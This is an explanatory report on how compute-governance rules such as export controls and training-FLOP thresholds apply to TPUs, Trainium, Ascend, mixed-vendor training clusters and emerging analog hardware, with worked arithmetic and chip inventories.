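# Compute governance for hybrid and specialised AI hardware

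## What compute governance does, and why the kind of chip matters

Compute governance uses control over computing hardware, and knowledge about it, to oversee the development of artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" is short for computing power. Developers of advanced models need a great deal of it, because training one means repeating a few simple arithmetic operations an enormous number of times on thousands of specialised chips. The United States already controls exports of its most powerful AI chips, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values.

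Officials wrote these rules mostly with graphics processing units (GPUs) in mind, especially those of the American firm Nvidia. AI work now also runs on Google's and Amazon's own chips and on systems that combine several kinds of processor. Laboratories and start-ups are testing devices that compute with analog currents, light, electrical spikes or qubits. The rules vary in how easily they apply to this other hardware, and some barely apply at all.

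*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard account of the field, describes three things that a government can do with compute. It can track chips to learn who is developing which systems ("visibility"). It can control access by subsidising some users and restricting others ("allocation"). And it can oversee use and respond when someone breaks a rule ("enforcement"). Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, was mainly a tracking measure that required companies to report large computing clusters and very large training runs. Governments allocate compute when they provide public research computers for academics or impose export controls. A cloud company that suspends a customer for misuse already practises a simple kind of enforcement.

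### Why governments reach for chips

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can easily copy them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. But a chip is a physical object, and while one user occupies it, another can't use it. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable.

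Large amounts of compute are detectable because they require many chips and a lot of power. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A box of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs 2,500 boxes and about 25.5 megawatts, before any cooling. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds the chips can disconnect everyone else. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and read their speed, memory and link bandwidth from a specification. The supply chain also depends on very few firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces.

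That last property has changed since 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre GPUs at over 90%. Nvidia's chips still make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip ownership from company earnings and analysts' figures. But Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs in-house. Epoch AI also estimates that the five largest cloud companies held 71% of AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Regulators therefore face more concentrated ownership and a wider mix of chips.

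The case for governing compute also depends on a link between compute and capability. Developers of notable models doubled their training compute about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years, and got better models as a result. But compute is only a rough guide to capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary of the longer work, notes that AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures at a superhuman level after fewer than 10²³ operations of training, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability each year. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models will still come from the few actors with the most compute, as long as scaling keeps improving models. That is a fair defence of overseeing frontier models, but it is much less useful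 to a government worried about one particular dangerous ability, because the compute needed to reach it keeps falling.

Compute governance also carries risks. Monitoring can expose private and commercial information, and control over compute concentrates power in whoever exercises it. Heim and colleagues conclude that "some things are better ungoverned" and would leave small-scale computing alone. They also tell readers to be suspicious of the longer work because several of its authors worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in the outcome.

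### The arithmetic, the memory and the links

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model. Meta's LLaMA-3 70B has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate that its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ in total. The model would have to produce about 45 trillion tokens before inference had used as many operations as training. Even so, most AI compute goes to inference, because popular services answer so many requests.

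The distinction between training and inference matters for rules that count only training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a legal threshold can reach the level of models above it if the developer uses far more compute when running it. Some specialised chips only run inference, so these rules do not cover their work.

The two operations per weight make up one multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. With inputs 3 and 5 and weights 2 and 4, it computes 3 × 2 = 6, then 6 + 5 × 4 = 26. That makes two multiply-accumulates, or four operations by the usual convention. AI chips do many of these at once. Norrie and Patil (2020), engineers at Google, described a grid of 128 by 128 units that can complete 16,384 multiply-accumulates in one tick of the chip's clock. Such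 grids also save energy. Jouppi (2025) explained in *Architectures for the AI Era* that most of a general-purpose processor's energy goes to control and fetching numbers, whereas in a 256-by-256 grid each number passes from unit to unit and is used more than a hundred times.

Numerical precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up arithmetic, usually with some loss of accuracy. The 70-billion-weight model fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Precision also complicates counting a chip's operations. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Jouppi (2021) describes, ran neural networks with 8-bit integers, so its multiply-accumulate units performed no floating-point operations. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues rate chips in "operations" per second instead of FLOP per second, and the US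 export-control measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed by bit length.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory, and for inference it often matters more than arithmetic speed. Under the "roofline" formula, a chip's attainable speed is the smaller of its peak speed and its bandwidth multiplied by the operations it performs per byte read. The weights of LLaMA-3 8B, for example, fill 16 gigabytes. To generate text for a single user, the chip must read all of them for every token, and it performs about one operation per byte. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists five stacks of high-bandwidth memory for Nvidia's H100, each supplying at most 819 gigabytes a second. That allows at best 256 tokens a second, or about 4 trillion operations a second. A chip with a peak of 1,000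 trillion would be using 0.4% of it. Serving many users together raises this percentage, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them, but peak speed is still a poor guide to inference speed.

Links between chips matter because the largest models do not fit on one device. Moving those 140 gigabytes takes about 11 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second, and about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* calls a model "communication bound" when exchanging data takes longer than the arithmetic. Such a model no longer scales well, which is the technical reason developers have put each training cluster in one place.

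### The families of hardware, and three kinds of "hybrid"

GPUs began as graphics chips. They run many calculations in parallel and remain the flexible default, especially for training. Custom accelerators, or ASICs, trade flexibility for efficiency on a narrow set of workloads. Examples include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, and the chips made by Cerebras and Groq. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes a TPU as basically a matrix-multiplication core attached to fast memory. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has circuits that the buyer can reconfigure after purchase.

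In-memory computing does arithmetic inside the memory array, either digitally or with analog quantities such as current. Ma and Patterson distinguish it from processing *near* memory, where logic and memory sit on neighbouring pieces of silicon, and criticise recent papers for blurring the two. A photonic processor does part of its arithmetic with light, unlike the optical cables already in common use, which only carry data. A neuromorphic chip is modelled on the brain. It keeps memory and computation together and often communicates in discrete spikes, so that it computes only when there is an event to process. A quantum processor computes with qubits, and a conventional computer normally uses it for one part of a task. Patel and Singh judge that neuromorphic and photonic chips are not ready for production at frontier scale, so most of the difficulties these chips pose for regulators have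 yet to arise.

People call three different arrangements "hybrid", and each raises its own problem for a regulator.

- On one package, a manufacturer joins different components into a single product. Ma and Patterson describe designs that put computing logic in the base layer of a memory stack. Here the difficulty is deciding what counts as the chip.
- In one cluster, an operator gives different servers different parts of a job. Many services already read the user's prompt on one group of servers and write the answer on another, and the two groups need not use the same chips. The difficulty is adding up unlike machines.
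- Across sites, one workflow passes between data centres, perhaps with different owners: a developer trains on GPUs in one country and refines the model on custom accelerators in another, say. No single operator then sees the whole.

Definitions of a "cluster" differ on whether the machines must be in one place. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Executive Order 14110 covered only machines in a single data centre, with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second and links above 100 gigabits a second. A workflow across two sites could therefore count as one cluster under the broader definition even if neither site met the order's definition.

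### What present rules take for granted

The rules rest on four assumptions about hardware. One is that every chip has a digital speed that can be compared with that of other chips. Analysts also rely on this assumption. Epoch AI's January 2026 count, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), converts five companies' chips into multiples of one Nvidia chip, the H100. The conversion is rough but usable for digital accelerators.

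Compute governance also depends on chips passing through identifiable factories and sellers. For now, most leading-edge chips do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that additional controls would give rival countries more reason to build their own computing ecosystem, which would take chips out of the supply chain that regulators can see.

Rule-makers also assume that the chips that matter are in large sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) defends this assumption, arguing that training very powerful models across a large number of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. The argument is persuasive for home computers, but it does not settle whether such models could be trained across a dozen medium-sized data centres, and the paper acknowledges that the feasibility of training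 across data centres is uncertain. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already trained models across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but these models had at most 10 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards.

The least supported assumption in compute governance is that chips, or their operators, can report what they have done. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Mechanisms that might provide one, such as signed statements from the chip itself, exist mostly as features of Nvidia's H100 or as unbuilt designs.

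| Hardware | Assumption under most strain |
|---|---|
| GPUs | Large sites, if training across several data centres improves |
| Custom accelerators | Identifiable sellers, since a company may design chips for its own use and never sell them; reporting, since each designer has its own tools |
| FPGAs | Comparable speed, which depends on the circuit the buyer loads |
| In-memory computing | Comparable speed, where the arithmetic is analog; identifiable factories, since memory makers become makers of processors |
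| Photonic processors | Comparable speed, since light does only part of the work |
| Neuromorphic chips | Comparable speed, large sites and established factories |
| Quantum processors | Comparable speed, since an operation on qubits has no fixed equivalent in FLOP |
| Hybrid systems | Reporting, since the total may appear in nobody's records |

Neuromorphic chips strain three of the four assumptions, more than any other family of chips does. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) goes further and calls compute thresholds "inapplicable" to such hardware. Its main case is a test of IBM's NorthPole chip, in which sixteen cards ran a language model of 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. The paper reports about 73 times the energy efficiency of an H100, but the comparison is skewed in NorthPole's favour because it handled 28 requests at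 a time and the H100 only one. The test undermines the use of electricity as a stand-in for compute, but it does not show that counting operations fails. The model was an ordinary one, and at two operations per weight per token it needed roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on any chip. The test also involved inference, while the legal thresholds concern training. The paper's claim about thresholds is stronger for chips that compute only when spikes arrive and go on learning in use, often in small devices far from any data centre, because the count then varies with the input and training has no clear end.

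Officials extending the rules to all this hardware, and auditors applying them, face the problems in a certain order. The first task is to list the chips in use and the experimental ones that could matter soon, because a definition written without this inventory will cover the wrong things. Officials can then define a covered chip and set a method for counting the compute of a training run that used several kinds. Only then can anyone trace covered chips from factory to data centre, or decide who needs a licence to buy them or rent them over the cloud. Checking what licensed users do with the chips depends on all these steps, since an inspector needs to know which machines to look at and what total to compare with the developer's report. Finally, officials revise the rules whenever the hardware changes, starting again with the inventory.

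## Taking stock of the specialised digital chips in use

An inventory of AI chips has one row for each chip model. The row records who designs the chip, who manufactures it, whether customers can buy it or only rent it, and whether it can train AI models or only run them. It also gives the chip's peak speed at each numerical precision, its memory, its links to other chips and the number installed.

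Google's Ironwood, the seventh generation of its TPU, shows how to fill in a row. Google designs the architecture, the American chip company Broadcom handles the physical design and the orders, and TSMC manufactures the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its count of chip sales. Customers used to rent TPUs through Google's cloud, but in July 2026 Google's executives told investors that the company had started selling some for customers to use on their own premises (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, 2026). Ironwood can train and run models. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 2,307 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 4,614 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Each chip has about 206 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which it can read at 7,380 gigabytes a second. A pod links up to 9,216 chips directly.

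The number of TPUs installed is the hardest entry to fill in, because Google does not publish it. Epoch AI estimates it by taking Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips, estimating Google's share and dividing by an estimated price per chip, about $12,000 for an Ironwood. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* uses a similar method to estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, with as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s. That is 2.5 H100s per chip, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates an Ironwood at about 2.3, so most of the shipment was probably Ironwood or something newer.

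These conversions divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are delivered, which may be some time before anyone switches them on.

### The cloud companies' own chips

Google designed separate chips for different jobs in the eighth generation of its TPU. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes TPU 8t as the chip for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and TPU 8i as the chip for generating text and for post-training, the later refinement. TPU 8t has the higher peak speed, 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second against 10.1 quadrillion. TPU 8i has more memory (288 gigabytes against 216), reads it about 30% faster, and has three times as much SRAM, the small, fast memory on the chip itself.

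The TPU 8t and TPU 8i also use different networks. Google connects up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional grid with opposite edges connected, which suits training because most traffic runs between neighbouring chips. A message may need 16 hops to cross a 1,024-chip grid of this kind, compared with at most seven in the TPU 8i network. Fewer hops help when a chip may need data from any other chip before the model can produce its next word.

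Google has since announced two more TPUs in the family, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still marked all four as "coming soon" in autumn 2026, so an inventory should list them as announced and exclude them from the installed total.

The published speeds of these chips are also hard to compare because they use different number formats. Ironwood's headline figure is for 8-bit numbers and TPU 8t's is for 4-bit numbers, so dividing one by the other exaggerates the progress between generations. ServeTheHome, reporting from the Hot Chips conference in 2026, noted that not all functions can use the 4-bit format and that training has to mix precisions. For TPU 8i, sources disagree about which format the figure refers to. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives a full pod of 1,152 chips a peak of 11.6 quintillion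 8-bit operations a second. Google's figure of 10.1 quadrillion per chip gives the same total, but Google labels it as 4-bit. Either one label is wrong or the chip runs both formats at the same speed. A TPU 8i matches the 8-bit speed of about five H100s if the 8-bit label is right, or about two and a half if it runs 8-bit numbers at half its 4-bit speed.

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through its cloud, and its largest customer for them is Anthropic. In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Each is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, so together they equal about 930,000 H100s. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. It based this estimate partly on satellite images of two large sites and on guesses about their share of the total, and it now uses Amazon's number.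 For the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, estimates of 2024 volumes range from 200,000 to 1 million. Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, but Epoch AI left it out of its count for lack of evidence.

Less is known about the other two programmes. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, which it develops with Broadcom. Epoch AI thinks most are older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power, so the chip count makes Meta's capacity look larger than it is. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has released little information about them.

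A single developer may use several of the chip types in the inventory. Anthropic trains and runs its models on a mix of TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. In October 2025 it planned to add up to a million TPUs during 2026, and its later deal with Google and Broadcom covers a further 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027.

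### Wafers, on-chip memory and fixed models

Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many separate chips. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole and uses it as one very large processor, so data can move between its parts without leaving the silicon. An inventory should therefore compare Cerebras processors with GPUs by speed and memory rather than by number of units. Cerebras machines can train models as well as run them. Epoch AI notes a major deal between Cerebras and OpenAI but found little information about revenue or shipments.

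Groq's chips run finished models and keep the weights in SRAM. A chip can read SRAM much faster than separate memory, which shortens the wait for each word. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip holds very little. Google's TPU 8i has 384 megabytes, which the company calls its highest amount so far. A model of 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so holding all of it in SRAM would take more than 520 chips of that capacity. At 4 bits per weight it would take about 130. A large number of chips that keep their weights in SRAM may therefore be serving one copy of a model. Such chips also need no high-bandwidth memory for the weights, so an official who looked for AI chips by tracking that memory would miss them.

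Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, and Nvidia later took over much of the business in what Epoch AI calls a quasi-acquisition. Groq's technology may therefore appear in Nvidia's products. If it does, an inventory arranged by company would need a new entry under Nvidia.

Some designers go further and build a model's weights into the circuits, so the chip doesn't need to fetch them. Such a chip runs only one model and cannot retrain it, although a designer could include some memory for small adjustments. The owner needs new chips to run a new version. The chip's peak speed means little for any other work, so the useful entries are the model it contains, the version, and the number of tokens it produces per second.

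Epoch AI's count covers six designers and excludes Cerebras, Groq and all makers of fixed-model chips. Epoch AI judges that the designers it leaves out together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It acknowledges that its research into most of these companies was fairly shallow, but reasonably argues that a company operating at the scale of Amazon's programme would be hard to overlook. The omission matters little to a regulator interested in total computing power, but matters more to one concerned with fast inference, in which Cerebras, Groq and the makers of fixed-model chips specialise.

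### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's leading accelerators. Analysts usually rate the Ascend 910B at 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, though figures range from 280 to 400 trillion depending on the variant. They usually rate the newer 910C at 800 trillion. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C and assumes it is double the 16-bit speed.

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000 and the research firm SemiAnalysis about 805,000. The government's number may cover only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei had relied on TSMC for the main silicon die and on imported high-bandwidth memory until the United States tightened its controls. Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, together equivalent to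 530,000 H100s. It follows SemiAnalysis because that firm gives far more detail than the others. This is reasonable, but it makes the total depend heavily on one source.

Sales by Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are better documented. The company disclosed in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of these were the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's data-centre chip, after subtracting about 7,200 small chips for devices, a number it infers from their revenue and price. Each Siyuan 590 is roughly a quarter as fast as an H100, so the year's sales equal fewer than 30,000 H100s. Because Cambricon reports unit sales, the chip count is accurate to within a few per cent, but the Siyuan 590's speed remains uncertain.

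| Chip | Designer | Access | Stated purpose | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Main memory | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU Ironwood | Google | Cloud rental; Google began selling some TPUs in 2026 | Training and inference | 2,307 at 16 bits; 4,614 at 8 bits | 206 GB | Probably much of the 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 |
| TPU 8t | Google | Announced | Pre-training | 12,600 at 4 bits | 216 GB | Not yet on general release |
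| TPU 8i | Google | Announced | Inference and reinforcement learning | 10,100, given as 4-bit by Google | 288 GB | Not yet on general release |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | Cloud rental | Training and inference | About two-thirds of an H100 | Similar to an H100 | Over 1.4 million by February 2026 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | Sold, almost all in China | Training and inference | About 800 at 16 bits | High-bandwidth memory, at least partly imported | About 600,000 in 2025 |

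### Reading on one chip, writing on another

Although an inventory lists chips separately, operators increasingly divide one job among several kinds of chip. Inference is the clearest example, because reading the user's prompt and writing the answer make different demands on a chip.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and the layer sizes that *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports for a model trained at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The chip can process all the tokens in a 4,096-token prompt together, so it reads the 200 gigabytes of weights once and performs about 820 trillion operations. At its 16-bit peak, an Ironwood would finish in a little over a third of a second. Writing the answer is slower, because the chip must read all the weights again for every token. Ironwood's memory bandwidth allows about 37 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes over 13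 seconds.

An operator can therefore save money by using different chips for the two stages:

1. A chip with fast arithmetic reads the prompt. As it does so, it stores intermediate results for each token, called the key-value cache, so that the model need not process the prompt again.
2. The operator's software copies the cache to another chip. For this model and prompt the cache fills about 1.6 gigabytes, which takes 0.13 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second.
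3. A chip with fast memory, which already holds its own copy of the weights, writes the answer and adds to the cache as it goes.

An operator can generate text faster by writing on Google's new TPU 8i than on its new TPU 8t. Judged by bandwidth alone, a TPU 8i could write about 43 tokens a second for one user of this model and a TPU 8t about 33, even though the TPU 8t has the higher peak rate of operations. Serving many users together narrows the difference between reading and writing but does not remove it. Each group of chips needs the whole model, and both must use the same cache format. An inspector who saw only the writing group would find chips with a low rate of operations and would know nothing about the reading work.

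### Inference chips inside a training run

Training by reinforcement learning has the same division. A model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts, which developers call sampling, is ordinary inference.

In each round, the training chips first send the current weights to the inference chips, which takes 16 seconds for the 100-billion-weight model over a 100-gigabit link. The inference chips generate many attempts at each task, a scorer grades them, and the training chips use the graded attempts to update the weights for the next round. Some systems let the inference chips keep generating attempts with slightly old weights so that neither group of chips has to wait.

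Inference chips can do a large share of the work. Sampling a token usually takes two operations per weight, and learning from it takes six, so sampling accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer learns from every attempt. If the developer samples four attempts for each one it learns from, sampling takes eight operations per weight for every six used in learning, or 57% of the total. Sampling takes up an even larger share of chip time because it uses the arithmetic units poorly. The method of counting training compute for a threshold needs to specify whether to include these operations.

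Google Cloud labels TPU 8i "Optimized for inference and reinforcement learning", and Gupta and Mugazambi write that both new chips support the whole life of a model, from training to serving. A developer can use a TPU 8i to serve customers one day and to train a model the next, and a list of hardware would not show the change.

### Splitting a model's layers across vendors' chips

Combining chips from different companies in pre-training is harder, because the chips have to exchange results at every step and each company supplies its own software. Tang and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements, having trained their 100-billion-weight model on four kinds of chip, which they call A, B, C and D and do not identify. The chips were poorly matched in speed and memory. Chip D had more than one and a half times the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's A100, an older GPU, but only 32 gigabytes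 of memory. Chip A was slower than an A100 but had 96 gigabytes.

They used pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a run of consecutive layers:

1. Software measures how long each kind of chip takes to process a layer and searches for the division that would finish soonest. The search took at most about 12 seconds for the clusters they report.
2. The first group processes a small batch of text through its layers and passes the results to the next group, then starts on another batch.
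3. When a batch reaches the last layer, the system works out the error and passes corrections back through the groups in reverse order.
4. Each group updates the weights of its own layers.

This arrangement suits mixed hardware because little data crosses the boundary between groups. For each 4,096-token sequence, one group passes on about 67 megabytes at 16-bit precision, whereas copying the whole model would mean transferring 200 gigabytes. An earlier system, *HETHUB* (2024), used the same principle to train Llama 2 models on up to 768 accelerators, with one AMD chip for every five from an unnamed manufacturer. Machines with different chips communicated over ordinary Ethernet at 25 gigabits a second, an eighth of the speed of the links within each single-type cluster.

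Tang and colleagues first trained the model separately on 256 chips of each kind. They then combined the groups and measured the speed as a percentage of the sum of the separate speeds, so 100% means that mixing the chips caused no loss of speed. The result depended on the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights.

| Cluster | Batch kept at 2 million tokens | Batch enlarged in proportion to the chips |
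|---|---|---|
| 768 chips of three kinds | 90% | 109% |
| 1,024 chips of four kinds | 77% | 104% |

Results above 100% were possible because each kind of chip in the mixed cluster did work that suited it better. A chip that is short of memory wastes computation when it has to train alone, for example by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. In the mixed cluster, chips with a lot of memory took the early layers, which need the most memory, and the faster chips with less memory took the later ones. The best result in any configuration was about 16% above the sum of the separate speeds.

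The 10% and 23% losses in the other column, where the batch was fixed, combine the effects of mixing chip types and enlarging the cluster. Spreading a fixed batch over three or four times as many chips lowers efficiency even when all the chips are identical, and Tang and colleagues ran no single-type cluster of 768 or 1,024 chips for comparison. A developer may still prefer to keep the batch fixed, because beyond some size a larger batch can slow learning per token. With the batch fixed, adding 256 of chip D raised the cluster's speed by about 9,600 tokens a second, whereas the same chips running alone processed about 25,500. An official who added up the groups' separate speeds would therefore have greatly overestimated the developer's gain.

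Much of the success came from software. In a test with 1,408 chips of two kinds, each training step took 26% longer when the software divided the layers evenly instead of according to each chip's ability, and 10% longer when data had to pass through the machines' central processors. Differences in rounding between vendors' chips could also have spoiled the training. Over 300 steps with a smaller model of 20 billion weights, the error on each kind of chip stayed on average within about 1.2% of the error on an A100. This is encouraging, but 300 steps are a very small part of a full training run.

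The experiment was also small by frontier standards. At its fastest, the 1,024-chip cluster processed about 114,000 tokens a second, or roughly 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, it would need more than four and a half years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The result makes mixed-vendor training credible for a laboratory with scarce or ageing chips, the situation Tang and colleagues had in mind, but does not show whether the method works with a hundred times as many chips.

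Commercial developers have already trained individual models on chips from more than one vendor. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* lists Amazon's Nova Pro, trained with Trainium and Nvidia chips, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, trained with Huawei's Ascend and Nvidia chips. The list does not show whether the developers used both kinds of chip for the same step, as in the Shanghai tests, or for separate stages of training.

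### Training across distant sites

Pipeline parallelism passes results between groups constantly, so long distances slow it down. Developers who want to use distant sites can instead give each site a complete copy of the model to train on its own, using different text, for a fixed number of steps. The sites then exchange and combine the total changes to their weights, and all continue from the same new copy. Each site can use a different kind of chip, as long as the sites agree on the format of the numbers they exchange.

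Two sites training a model together spend much less time waiting if they exchange weight changes less often. Suppose each site has a cluster like the one in Shanghai, which needs about 70 seconds for a step with a batch of 8 million tokens. Exchanging the changes to 100 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about 27 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. The sites would spend 96% of their time waiting if they did this after every step, but about 4% if they did it every 500 steps, or after almost ten hours of work.

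Faster clusters lose this advantage. A site with a hundred times the speed would finish the same 500 steps in about six minutes and then wait 27 minutes for the exchange. To get back to 4%, it would need a link of 100 gigabits a second, or it would have to compress the changes or exchange them less often. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so longer gaps increase the risk that the combined model learns less well. The cross-continent models that Ansari describes had at most 10 billion weights, so there is no public demonstration that the method works at frontier scale.

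Large companies can avoid some of these limits by owning the network. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's software can now run more than a million TPUs as a single training cluster, which Tom's Hardware describes as extending across multiple sites. Each of the new network fabrics links about 134,000 TPU 8t chips, so a million chips would need about eight fabrics. Google's statement describes what its system can do, not a finished training run. Still, an inventory that listed each building separately would understate how many chips such a company could use to train one model.

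### Where an inventory misleads

The column for training or inference is the most problematic, because manufacturers label a chip by what it does best, which doesn't limit what else it can do. Google's inference chip, TPU 8i, has 80% of the peak speed of its dedicated training chip, TPU 8t. Google Cloud describes TPU 8tx as a chip for confidential inference that is "also great for small-scale training". It also promises that TPU 8i Max will deliver double the compute of TPU 8i. If the doubling applies to each chip, the peak would be about 20 quadrillion operations a second, well above that of TPU 8t. The dispute over exports of the H20, the reduced chip that Nvidia made for China, involves the same uncertainty about what an inference chip is.

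A better inventory would replace that column with two. The first would record whether the chip can update weights at all, which an engineer can test. The second would record what the operator currently uses the chip for, with a date. A fixed-model chip would get a "no" in the first column but could still contribute to training, since another model can learn from the text it generates.

A chip's recorded peak speed can be a poor guide to its performance. In the Shanghai tests, chip D had the highest peak speed of the four kinds, but when each kind trained alone it processed fewer tokens a second than chips A and B because it ran short of memory and lost time on communication. Epoch AI cautions that its H100 conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. An official estimating how many users a company can serve should also use memory bandwidth.

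Ownership has become harder to record now that Google sells TPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for estimating chip ownership assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, and Epoch AI intends to revisit this once outside customers own some. Before such sales, the company that designed a chip usually owned it but was not reliably its user, as Anthropic's large share of Amazon's chips illustrates. Chips that a company makes for itself and never sells are also hard to track, because there are no sales to trace.

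Inventories also tend to drop old hardware too early. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that the old ones hardly affect the total. That is sound for a worldwide count, but a developer that cannot buy new chips has good reason to keep its old ones, and Tang and colleagues built their system partly to use them. An inventory meant to cover such a developer should include chips that a frontier laboratory would have scrapped.

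Finally, an accurate list of chips does not show which chips trained which model. Hugging Face reports that Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. For the other 62%, an official would have to ask the developer.

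## Judging when analog, photonic, neuromorphic and quantum hardware could matter

Every chip in the inventory so far is digital, and companies have either installed it in large numbers or announced it for use. Analog, photonic, neuromorphic and quantum devices are at an earlier stage, and an impressive laboratory result is weak evidence that anyone could soon train or serve a large model with them.

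Six questions help an official decide which of these devices to watch. Has the device run a large model? Has it trained one? What numerical precision did it use? What share of the work stayed on ordinary digital chips? How many devices has the maker built? Can a developer move an existing model onto the device with existing software? Google's TPU passes on all six. As a guide to "large", the model in the Shanghai tests had 100 billion weights, and the EU's threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵ training operations. It also matters whether a result comes from a real chip or a simulation, because researchers can simulate a device years before anyone builds it.

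### Analog in-memory computing

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through it. Wong, Feinberg and Ghose (2026), in *DARTH-PUM*, describe how a grid of such cells multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights:

1. The operator programs the weights into the cells before the model runs.
2. Converters turn the input numbers into voltages, one for each row of the grid.
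3. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so each cell performs one multiplication.
4. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into a shared wire, where they add up.
5. Another converter measures the total current and turns it back into a digital number.

For example, if a column has conductances of 2 and 4 and the rows have voltages of 3 and 5, the column's current is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. A digital chip reaches the same total in two multiply-accumulates. A grid of 512 by 256 weights performs 131,072 multiply-accumulates at once this way. Because the weights stay in place, the chip avoids the repeated memory reads that slow GPUs when they generate text.

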